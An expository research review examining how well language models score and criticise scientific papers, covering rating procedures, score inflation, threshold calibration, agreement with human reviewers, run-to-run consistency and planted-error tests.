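These systems differ in model, prompt, input and test papers, so their results do not show which way of producing a score works best. Huang and Zhou held the rest fixed and varied the procedure, using the sample of 232 ICLR 2025 papers that they had spread over the whole range of human scores. GPT-4o-mini read only each paper's title and abstract. The five procedures were:

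- Direct rating: the model scores one paper at a time from 1 to 10, following a description of what the scores mean.
- Anchor rating: the model does the same, but also sees three ICLR 2024 papers on similar topics with their average review scores.
- Group rating: the model sees five papers together and scores each of them.
- Elo: the model picks the better of two papers, and the rating system used in chess turns the results into scores.
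- Swiss tournament: the model again compares two papers, but after a random first round each paper meets others with a similar record. After eight rounds, the wins, ties and losses determine the scores.

In the Elo system, papers A and B have ratings R_A and R_B before they meet. The expected result for A is

E_A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

and its new rating is

R′_A = R_A + 32(S_A − E_A),

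where S_A is 1 if A wins, ½ for a tie and 0 if A loses. Suppose A has a rating of 1,600 and B has 1,400. Then E_A is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76. If the model prefers B, A drops by 32 × 0.76 = 24.3 points to 1,575.7, and B rises by the same amount to 1,424.3. If it prefers A, as expected, A gains only 7.7 points. Elo assumes the same kind of curve as Bradley-Terry but updates after every comparison, so the final ratings depend on the order in which the results arrive.

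Huang and Zhou then rescaled the Elo and Swiss ratings to the conference's scale, so that the lowest-rated paper got a 1 and the highest a 10. The human scores for the 232 papers averaged 5.16.

| Procedure | Rank correlation with human scores | Score inflation | Share of scores from 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.42 | +2.13 | 97% |
| Anchor | 0.37 | +2.51 | 94% |
| Group | 0.39 | +1.98 | 68% |
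| Elo | 0.41 | +0.67 | 37% |
| Swiss | 0.08 | +0.04 | 28% |

Direct rating and Elo ordered the papers about equally well. The difference of 0.012 between their rank correlations has a 95% confidence interval from −0.127 to 0.151. The Swiss tournament had almost no inflation but could barely order the papers. Its average score was close to the human average partly because fixing the ends of the scale at 1 and 10 pulls the average towards the middle, whatever the model's preferences.

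The anchors were supposed to show the model where human scores lie, but the model inflated its scores more with them. Huang and Zhou blame the choice of anchors. They had used only papers on which all reviewers agreed, and few of these had very high or very low scores. That could explain why the model's scores did not spread out, but not why they averaged about 7.7 when the anchor papers averaged 5.14.

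Group rating has a different weakness, in that papers earlier in the prompt got higher scores even when Huang and Zhou shuffled the order. The correlation between position and score averaged −0.28.

### Ordering papers and placing scores

A model can rank papers correctly without giving them scores in the right range. Suppose reviewers give five papers mean scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a model gives them 6.2, 6.5, 6.9, 7.3 and 7.8. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. But if the acceptance threshold is 6, the reviewers accept two papers and the model accepts all five. Raising the threshold to 7 for the model's scores would make its decisions match the reviewers'.

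Direct rating had a severe version of this problem. It rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, compared with 66.4% for Elo. Its accuracy was 42.2%, lower than the 60.3% it would have had by rejecting every paper. But its AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.682, about the same as Elo's 0.672.

One of the rejected papers shows how scores become inflated. It proposed a way to map the history of a scientific field with word embeddings, and all three human reviewers gave it a 1. GPT-4o-mini called the approach novel, as the paper's own title does, said that the method "appears sound", and gave it a 7. The model also said that the clarity and depth of analysis could be better, but on the prompt's scale a 7 or 8 means a solid contribution with minor issues. An abstract describes a paper's merits and seldom its flaws, so a model that reads only the abstract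 has little reason to give a low score.

Models can inflate scores even when they read the whole paper. In Idahl and Ahmadi's test, general models given the full text gave average scores as high as 8.1. Newer models also inflate scores, as GPT-5 did for ICLR 2026 papers.

The size of the error also depends on the model and the prompt. With the same direct-rating prompt, inflation was 3.42 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4o-mini was lenient here but had rejected nearly every paper when The AI Scientist prompted it for a verdict. Developers therefore cannot measure inflation once and subtract the same amount from every model's scores.

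Averaging more reviews does not remove inflation either. Huang and Zhou ran direct rating five times on 230 of the papers. Averaging the five scores raised the rank correlation from 0.396 to 0.482, compared with 0.410 for Elo using the same number of model calls. With the threshold still at 6, Cohen's kappa (agreement with human verdicts beyond chance) stayed at about 0.05, because averaging reduces random variation between runs but does not lower the scores overall.

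### Moving the threshold

Huang and Zhou also ran direct rating, Elo and the Swiss tournament on all 11,513 scored submissions to ICLR 2025. For accept and reject decisions, they excluded withdrawn papers, leaving 8,655. They counted a paper as rejected if human reviewers had scored it below 6, and 59.5% of the papers were rejected by this rule. Direct rating, now the average of three runs, gave so few scores below 6 that it caught only 0.5% of these rejections, and its kappa was 0.004.

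They then moved each procedure's threshold so that it rejected the same share of papers as the human reviewers, or as close to that share as its scores allowed. For direct rating, the new threshold was 7.67. Only 1.8% of its scores were below 7, so acceptance now depended mostly on how many of the three runs had given an 8 instead of a 7. Moving the threshold changed no scores or rankings, so the rank correlation stayed at 0.204.

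| Procedure | Kappa with a threshold of 6 | Kappa with the matched threshold | Accuracy with the matched threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.004 | 0.112 | 57.7% |
| Elo | 0.076 | 0.079 | 55.6% |
| Swiss | 0.061 | 0.078 | 55.6% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |

Direct rating went from last place to first, using a quarter as many model calls as Elo. Elo had done better at a fixed threshold mainly because its scores were already in roughly the right place, partly because they had been stretched to a 1-to-10 scale. Zhang and colleagues found that comparisons worked better than ratings, but they judged both by later citations, so the two results do not directly conflict.

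The corrected verdicts were still poor. With its new threshold, direct rating rejected 66.9% of the papers that humans had scored below 6, but the published figures imply that it also rejected about 56% of those scored 6 or more. None of the three procedures was as accurate as rejecting every paper. When Huang and Zhou used ICLR's actual decisions instead of the reviewers' scores, direct rating beat that baseline by 0.3 percentage points. Moving a threshold doesn't change how a model ranks papers, so with a rank correlation of only 0.204, it could help only a little.

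These accuracies come from a small model reading abstracts, but the threshold effect also applies to stronger systems, because it follows from the arithmetic. Comparing two reviewers at the same fixed threshold can favour the one whose scores happen to be closer to the human scale, even if the other ranks papers better.

Matching the rejection rate also requires knowing it, and Huang and Zhou took theirs from the outcomes they were trying to predict. A large conference could estimate its rate well from previous years. ICLR rejected 57% of the papers it decided on in 2025 and 61% in 2026, and its organisers could run the model on every submission before choosing a threshold. An author who uploads a single draft, or an automated research system that grades its own papers one at a time, has no such pool of submissions. They have to use a threshold set on past conference papers, which will be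 wrong if the model inflates scores more for their kind of paper than for the conference papers.

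## Do models agree with human reviewers as well as humans agree with each other?

The best-known claim that models agree with human reviewers as well as humans agree with each other comes from Lu and colleagues, who developed The AI Scientist. They tested their Automated Reviewer on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, which may have been in the model's training data, and on papers from 2025, which came out too late to be in it. They compared its results with the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers, and concluded that the model performs on par with human reviewers.

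| | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | Share of rejected papers it accepts | Share of accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 52% | 17% |
| Reject everything, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
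| Reject everything, ICLR 2025 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The scores in the human row are slightly lower than those calculated from the experiment's published counts. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, which gives the second committee an accuracy of 0.77 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.67.

### Equal balanced accuracy from opposite errors

On the 2025 papers, the model has the same two error rates as the human reviewers, but swapped. The second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted, while the model accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Balanced accuracy is the same for both because it depends only on the average of the two rates.

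The difference is easier to see on the same set of papers. If p is the share of papers that the first committee accepted, the second committee's accuracy is 0.48p + 0.83(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.73 gives p = 0.286, or about 29 papers in 100. The second committee accepts 14 of those 29 and 12 of the other 71. A model with the 2025 error rates accepts 24 of the 29, but also 37 of the 71.

The model may have a lower threshold for acceptance, which recalibration could correct. But a stricter threshold helps only if the model can rank the 61 papers it accepts. Suppose it has to cut them to 26, as many as the human committee accepted. If it ranks the 61 no better than chance, the 26 will include about 10 papers that the first committee accepted and 16 that it rejected, for a balanced accuracy of 0.57. Lu and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show how well the model would do if it had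 to be as selective as a human committee.

The AUC would normally help here because it covers every possible threshold. Lu and colleagues report AUCs of 0.69 and 0.65, almost the same as the balanced accuracies. The two measures are equal when the AUC is calculated from accept or reject verdicts alone, so these AUCs probably add no information.

On the older papers, the model is no more accurate than a program that rejects everything, but on the 2025 papers it is seven percentage points more accurate. The human committee's accuracy of 0.73 is only slightly better than that of rejecting everything, which would score about 0.71 because the first committee rejected about 71% of the papers.

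Lu and colleagues report a significant advantage for the model on F1, but their tests of accuracy, on subsamples of the papers, found no significant difference. F1 depends heavily on the share of papers the conference accepts. A program that accepts everything finds every accepted paper, and its precision equals the acceptance rate p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). ICLR had accepted 35% of the older test papers, so this program would get an F1 of 0.52 on them, above the human committee's 0.49. On the 2025 papers, with 44% accepted, it would get 0.61.

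The same effect makes F1 scores from different years hard to compare. ICLR accepted 31% of decided papers in 2020 and 42% in 2025, based on the decision counts in *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026). Accepting every paper would have earned an F1 of 0.47 in 2020 and 0.60 in 2025. The Automated Reviewer's F1 rose from 0.62 on the older papers to 0.67 on the 2025 ones, even though its balanced accuracy fell.

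For a fair comparison, the model's error rates can be applied to a sample with the human acceptance rate. If f is the share of rejected papers that the model accepts and m the share of accepted papers that it rejects, then

F1 = 2p(1 − m) / (2p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f + pm).

With p = 0.286, the model's F1 is 0.56 using its error rates from the older papers and 0.53 using those from 2025. Both are above the human committee's 0.49, but the model's lead shrinks from 0.13 to 0.07 with the older error rates and from 0.18 to 0.04 with the 2025 ones.

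This adjustment assumes that the model would make errors at the same rates on NeurIPS papers, which nobody has tested. Lu and colleagues say the comparison is not exact because the two conferences had different papers. They had little choice, since ICLR is the only main machine learning conference that releases all its decisions and the 2021 experiment is the only modern one of its kind.

The Automated Reviewer may also have accepted so many papers partly because it read revised versions. Lu and colleagues took their ICLR data from a public dataset, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* points out that this dataset contains manuscripts that authors had already revised in response to reviewers. If the Automated Reviewer read those manuscripts, it judged papers after their authors had fixed some of the flaws that human reviewers had seen.

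### Samples with few borderline papers

The best version of ReviewerToo, Sahu and colleagues' system of reviewer personas, also looks close to human performance. It matched ICLR's decisions on 81.8% of 1,963 papers from 2025, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The gap is a little wider in balanced accuracy, where ReviewerToo scored 80.1% and the average human reviewer scored 84.1%.

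The human figure is surprisingly high. A second committee at NeurIPS matched the first on only 73% of papers, according to Lu and colleagues' table, yet a single reviewer does much better here. The choice of papers explains part of the difference. ICLR accepted 3,708 papers in 2025 and chose 593 of them for talks or "spotlights", an honour between a talk and an ordinary poster. Sahu and colleagues included all 593 but only 300 of the 3,115 posters. Talks and spotlights therefore make up 66% of the accepted papers in their sample, compared with 16% at the conference. About half of the papers in the rejected group were withdrawn by their authors, often a sign of poor reviews. The sample therefore has few borderline cases, which makes it easier for both people and models to sort.

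Huang and Zhou's data show how much the sample can matter. With its threshold matched to the human rejection rate, GPT-4o-mini's direct rating had a kappa of only 0.112 on all decided ICLR 2025 papers, even averaged over three runs. On their small sample, which spanned the full range of human scores, a single run reached 0.288.

The human reviewers in ReviewerToo's comparison also had an advantage over the model. Sahu and colleagues compared each reviewer with the official decision, which the area chair had based partly on that reviewer's score. A reviewer from outside the process would probably have matched fewer decisions. The gap of two percentage points therefore does not measure the difference between a model and an independent human reviewer, and it may make the model look worse than it is.

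A better reason for doubt is that the result depends on how the system combines its reviews. A metareviewer that read the reviews of all the personas reached 81.8% accuracy, but a majority vote reached 75.1% and an average 64.8%. With only the three best personas, the metareviewer reached 74.8%. Adding the neutral persona to those three lowered its accuracy to 61.2%, although that persona alone was right on 70.6% of papers. A sound way of combining reviews shouldn't lose almost 14 points when it gets one more reasonable review. The 81.8% is also the best of several combinations tried on the same test papers, so it is probably somewhat too high.

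### One reviewer or several

The human standard also depends on how many reviewers are on each side of the comparison. In Huang and Zhou's data, one reviewer's score correlates at about 0.45 with the mean of the paper's other reviewers, while the mean scores of two separate panels of four would correlate at about 0.66. A model that correlates at 0.5 with the target score therefore predicts it better than a typical reviewer but worse than a second panel would.

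*PRAIB* tests models against the lower of these standards. Żurawicki and colleagues had five models review 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, 100 from each conference in each year from 2021 to 2025, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same paper and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, if the ratings had nothing to do with which paper they belonged to. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Unlike a rank correlation, alpha falls if one reviewer's ratings are consistently higher than another's.

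| Reviewer | Alpha at ICLR | Alpha at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers among themselves | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| OpenReviewer (fine-tuned Llama 8B) | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

GPT-5 agreed with the human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. The reviewers' alpha of 0.34 at ICLR is close to the reliability of a single reviewer's score, so this is evidence that GPT-5 can stand in for one reviewer, not for a committee.

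Some of the agreement may come from memorized reviews. The reviews of the oldest papers had been public for years when OpenAI trained GPT-5. The problem is more serious for OpenReviewer, which Idahl and Ahmadi trained on ICLR and NeurIPS reviews written since 2022. Its training data probably included reviews of some of the test papers, so its near-human alpha is weak evidence that a small fine-tuned model can judge new work.

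In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl and colleagues avoid both this problem and the problem of revised manuscripts. They collected 50 random submissions to ICLR 2026 in the versions that reviewers had seen and switched off web search. GPT-5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the mean human scores but were 2.5 points too high on average.

The Spearman-Brown formula can translate this correlation of 0.60 into an equivalent number of human reviewers. The mean of k reviewers correlates with the mean of n others at √(r_k · r_n), where r_k and r_n are the reliabilities of the two means. The 50 papers had 3.8 reviewers on average. If a single score was as reliable in 2026 as in 2025, a panel of about 2.6 other people would also reach 0.60. However, 50 papers are too few to establish this equivalence, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs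 from roughly 0.38 to 0.75, which corresponds to a range from less than one reviewer to more than ten.

Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) describes a larger test, by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, that gave a similar number for a group of models. On 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences, a panel of eight models agreed with human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

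### Which model and which prompt

These results don't hold for language models in general. On the same 50 papers, the rank correlation with the human means was 0.60 for GPT-5, 0.09 for Qwen3-VL and −0.02 for Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5 scored accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones, compared with 1.53 for the human reviewers, partly because its scores vary less in general. Relative to the spread of scores within the accepted and rejected groups, its gap was about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for the human means. As before, this comparison favors the human means because they influenced the decisions.

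Newer models differ just as much. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six models review the same 150 papers. Four rated between 80% and 99% of the papers as a weak accept or better, while Claude Haiku did so for 7% and Claude Sonnet for 17%. ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions. Different thresholds could make these rates similar, but the models also ranked the papers differently. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, so a good result for one model is poor evidence about another.

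The choice of prompt can affect ratings as much as the choice of model. Żurawicki and colleagues had each model review the papers with two different prompts and measured how well the two sets of ratings agreed. GPT-5's alpha between the two sets was 0.76 on ICLR papers and 0.47 on NeurIPS papers. For the other four models, alpha was near zero or negative, and they conclude that prompt wording affects these models' scores more than the paper's content does. That conclusion may be too strong, because alpha also falls if one prompt raises every score, although even a uniform shift would change the verdicts at a fixed threshold.

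Prompts may also explain why GPT-5's ratings seem well calibrated in one study and badly inflated in another. Its alpha matched the human one in *PRAIB*, which could not have happened if its ratings had been 2.5 points too high. Żurawicki and colleagues gave GPT-5 the exact rating labels that each conference used that year. Fichtl and colleagues also supplied ICLR's reviewing guidelines, but had GPT-5 write the review one field at a time, each building on the previous ones. This procedure or the difference in papers could have raised the scores, but neither study shows which.

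### Good papers and the best papers

Models do worse when they must make finer distinctions than accept or reject. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez matched rejected papers, posters and talks from ICLR 2026 by topic so that models could not succeed by preferring certain subjects. They removed any sign of the decision from the PDFs and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each review every paper once, without web access.

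All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones. The median rating from GPT-5.4 and Claude was 6 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected ones, while Gemini's medians were 8 and 6. But none of the models rated talks significantly higher than posters. The median for both groups was 6 with GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 8 with Gemini. Mean human ratings were higher for talks than for posters, and the difference was far too large to be chance.

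Some of this failure comes from the rating scale. The prompt allowed only 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and no model ever used 0 or 10. If a model's assessment of a talk was only slightly better than its assessment of a poster, both would usually have received the same rating, whereas the mean of several human ratings can take many values in between. Averaging several runs of each model might have revealed a difference. The human reviewers had also helped decide which papers became talks. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez add that the choice of talks depends on discussion and limited space as well as quality, so the result does not prove that models cannot recognise excellent work.

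Still, the result makes it harder to assume that raising a lenient reviewer's threshold will make it selective. If a model gives the same rating to most of the papers it rates favorably, a higher threshold will either keep nearly all of them or discard nearly all of them. The Automated Reviewer uses a different model and a ten-point scale, so it may do better, but confirming that would require testing it at a human acceptance rate.

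Models also have trouble at the lower end of the scale. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. For each possible rating, they gave the model an example paper on which all human reviewers had agreed. The model still overrated papers that people had rated low, and came closer to the human ratings for papers that people had rated highly. A model that mostly gives high ratings would be expected to show this pattern, because it has little room to overrate a paper that people already consider excellent. Its closer agreement on strong papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it understands them better.

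In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's sample, only Gemini was lenient throughout. It gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8, while GPT-5.4 and Claude gave none of them an 8. Those two models did not differ significantly from the human average on rejected papers or posters, but they rated talks lower than people did and failed to pick out the papers that reviewers liked best.

### Reviewing the same paper again

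Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give the same paper different scores. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports an experiment in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for 30% to 35%. For at least 91.5% of papers, all ten scores were within one point of each other.

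Nearly all human reviewers would also fail Voss's standard, which treats a reviewer as unreliable if their score changes by even one point between two readings of the same paper. The reliability and spread of ICLR 2025 scores imply that two people who review the same paper differ by about 1.5 points on average. Requiring ten identical scores in a row is also very strict. A model that gave its usual score for a paper 94.5% of the time would do so ten times in a row for only 57% of papers (0.945¹⁰).

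A program that gave every paper a 6 would be perfectly consistent but could not distinguish between papers, so a model's random variation has to be compared with the differences between papers. Huang and Zhou did this for GPT-4o-mini, which rated papers from their titles and abstracts. On their smaller sample, the reliability of a single rating was 0.417, meaning that more than half of the variation in scores came from differences between runs on the same paper. When they ran the model three times on all 11,513 scored submissions, the rankings from two runs had an average correlation of only 0.363. Most of the model's scores lay within two points of each other, so a change of one point could move a paper past a large part of the field.

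Current models that read whole papers are probably steadier, though it's impossible to tell by how much from the Auckland figures without knowing the spread between papers. Agents that grade research against a detailed rubric also vary from one run to the next. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, two AI graders each judged the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. A submission had to satisfy every relevant rubric item to pass, so a different judgment on a single item could change the overall grade.

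Averaging several runs reduces this random variation, but it cannot make scores from different models interchangeable. Guo found that verdicts on the same papers change between versions of a model, and recommends that users keep track of the version and check the threshold. Lu and colleagues' balanced accuracy of 0.66, for instance, was measured with o4-mini, using their prompts and five-review procedure. A newer model in the same program might judge papers better, but it would need its own comparison with human decisions before anyone could rely on its verdicts.

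## Do models raise the same criticisms as human reviewers, and are their errors independent?

Two reviewers can give a paper the same score for unrelated reasons. One might give it a 5 because the main proof has a gap, and another because the experiments use only two datasets. Their scores agree perfectly, although the authors would have to fix different things, and an area chair might forgive the missing datasets but not the gap. Several recent studies therefore compare criticisms instead of scores. These studies also help show whether several models provide more information than one, which depends on whether the models miss the same problems.

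### Experts rate the criticisms

The most detailed evidence comes from the natural sciences. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals had published the referees' reports, and the pre-review manuscripts were available, so the models could read the same text as the referees. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each ran as an agent that could open the manuscript, supplementary files and code, and search the web. Each could raise at most five criticisms per paper.

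A scientist from the paper's subfield rated each criticism on up to three points:

- Correctness: whether the problem exists and the reviewer states it clearly.
- Significance, for correct criticisms: whether fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper (2), it is marginal, like a typo (1), or the reviewer should have left it out (0).
- Evidence, for correct criticisms of at least marginal significance: whether the reviewer supports the point well enough.

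The last column below gives the share of criticisms that were correct, had the highest significance and came with enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human review of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance | Enough evidence | Passed on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
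| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. GPT-5.2's overall lead over that reviewer was statistically significant (p = 0.009), while the other two models' leads were not.

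These percentages may favour reviewers who raise few points. The limit of five criticisms encourages models to leave out minor remarks, whereas human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms. The top-rated human reviews received 544 ratings that passed on all three criteria, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2, so the best human reviewer made about twice as many useful criticisms. Kim and colleagues see the limit as a stricter test for the models, and a follow-up benchmark that used AI judges instead of the scientists gives this view some support. GPT-5.4 made twice as many criticisms when it was allowed 15 instead of five, and the share that passed stayed at about 95%.

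The scientists also seem to have known which reviews came from AI, since the questionnaire asked them which AI reviewers matched the best human one. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of cases. Significance was the hardest point to rate consistently, with two scientists agreeing on it only 60% of the time when they rated the same criticism.

The scientists rated the significance of a criticism by how much a correction would improve the paper, which is separate from the paper's importance. A missing control, for example, can be a serious flaw in a study that nobody will ever use. All 82 papers had been accepted by selective journals, so the study could not test whether models can tell important research from unimportant research. GPT-5.2's 60% is good evidence that it can help authors improve a paper, but not that it can choose which papers deserve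 attention.

### Recurring weaknesses

The scientists also wrote comments, and Kim and colleagues sorted the 260 that described weaknesses of the AI reviews into 16 types. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, a GPT-5.2 review criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because researchers at CERN keep such details in-house and nobody expects them to be published. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

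GPT-5.2 was wrong about the CERN paper only if one accepts the field's norm. Its request would be reasonable by general standards of open science, but the expert marked it down for not knowing a reviewing convention. A model that had learned more conventions would have done better here without understanding the physics any better.

A further 37 comments described reading errors, in which a model criticised a paper for omitting something it contained. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality study for ignoring a known bias in climate models, but the paper described a calibration procedure that corrected it. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the agents' limited memory. When an agent has read more than it can hold at once, it summarises what it has read and can lose details.

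The models did best on work that people tend to skip. Experts praised the models' statistical and methodological checks in 45 comments and their inspection of the authors' code in 28. In a paper on neural networks for quantum mechanics, GPT-5.2 compared the central formula with the algorithm and the code and found they did not clearly match. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

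The same thoroughness may lead models to give details too much weight. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that many criticisms in model-written reviews come from the appendix, where authors usually put material they consider secondary.

### How much the criticisms overlap

Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as the same if they made the same complaint about the same part of a paper. They matched criticisms using GPT-5.4 and corrected for its error rate. When they paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another, 20.9% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI reviewer.

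Review length explains part of the sixfold difference between AI and human reviewer pairs. Two reviewers who made the same four points would match on 4 of the 16 possible pairs of points, or 25%, but two who made the same nine points would match on 9 of 81, or 11%. Human reviews were about twice as long as AI reviews, so their percentage would have been lower even if their opinions were equally similar. But length can account for only about a factor of two, so the AI reviewers still repeated each other far more than the human reviewers did.

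Coverage, the share of one reviewer's criticisms that another reviewer also raises, is easier to interpret. A single AI reviewer covered 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as another human did (26%). Replacing one of several human reviewers with a model would therefore reduce variety only slightly. Three models together covered 46%, although they criticised the same part of the paper in 83% of cases. If each had an independent 27% chance of raising a given point, together they would cover 1 − 0.73³, or 61%. Some of this shortfall would occur with any reviewers, because some problems are easier to notice than others. Shared blind spots would also produce a shortfall.

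The models also made criticisms that no human had raised, and these made up 26% of their total. The experts judged 82% of these correct, about the same share as for the rest.

### Paid experts and a conference survey

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report a much clearer advantage for AI. They used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on papers before authors submit them to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews, which authors mostly rated highly. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts twice, once with the experts' instructions and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. King and Worthington found that the AI reviews were better on every measure they constructed, contained no invented sources, and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the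 human reviews.

Different human baselines may explain why the lower error rate seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human. Kim and colleagues chose that human from up to three referees, while most rapidPeer papers had only one reviewer. Kim and colleagues' AI reviewers were at least as accurate as the lowest-rated referees. King and Worthington also used a newer model and papers from different fields.

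King and Worthington's main judge was another model, GPT-5.5, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both orders of presentation. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, even when it could read the manuscript. Models can favour text written by other models, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They had three former journal editors judge ten of the pairs without knowing which review was which, and the editors preferred the AI review in most cases. Ten papers are too few to establish how large the advantage is.

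Two other comparisons that King and Worthington cite had conflicting results. On 119 *BMJ Open* articles, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know each review's source rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

The rapidPeer reviewers were supposed to help authors revise, not to decide whether a paper was good enough for a particular journal. King and Worthington therefore studied only the reviewers' advice, and they did not measure whether it led to better papers.

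The AAAI conference tested AI reviews on live submissions, producing a clearly labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system checked each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code and search the literature, and it criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewers.

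Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses comparing AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They rated the AI reviews better on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantages in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondents had not considered (0.61). The AI reviews did worse on the other three. Respondents thought they overemphasized minor issues more than human reviews did (by 0.38 points), contained more technical errors (0.22) and made more wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

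These averages compare different mixes of respondents. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. They may also have resented human reviews more, because those came with scores. The effects were smaller among committee members, whose answers are probably the better guide. Of these members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

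### Tests with planted errors

To measure how many errors a model misses, some researchers insert errors into papers and count how many it finds. Surveys and preferences cannot measure this, because nobody knows how many errors an ordinary paper contains.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A reviewer has to know what a paper of that kind should contain to notice an omission.

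*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) tested four models on 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Hamroun added one methodological or statistical flaw to each article, and the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Yet they recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the original articles, with rates for individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. A model that asks for major revision every time can't help an editor separate sound papers from flawed ones. Some of the complaints may have been justified, since published papers can contain errors.

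Models are also more likely to find an error when it is important. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) mapped how the claims, evidence and methods in each of 257 machine learning papers depended on one another, then inserted 1,164 contradictions across the papers. Review systems found contradictions more often when they were close to a main claim. This is reassuring, but the inserted contradictions may be easier to find than real errors, since human raters thought that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit smoothly with the sentences around them.

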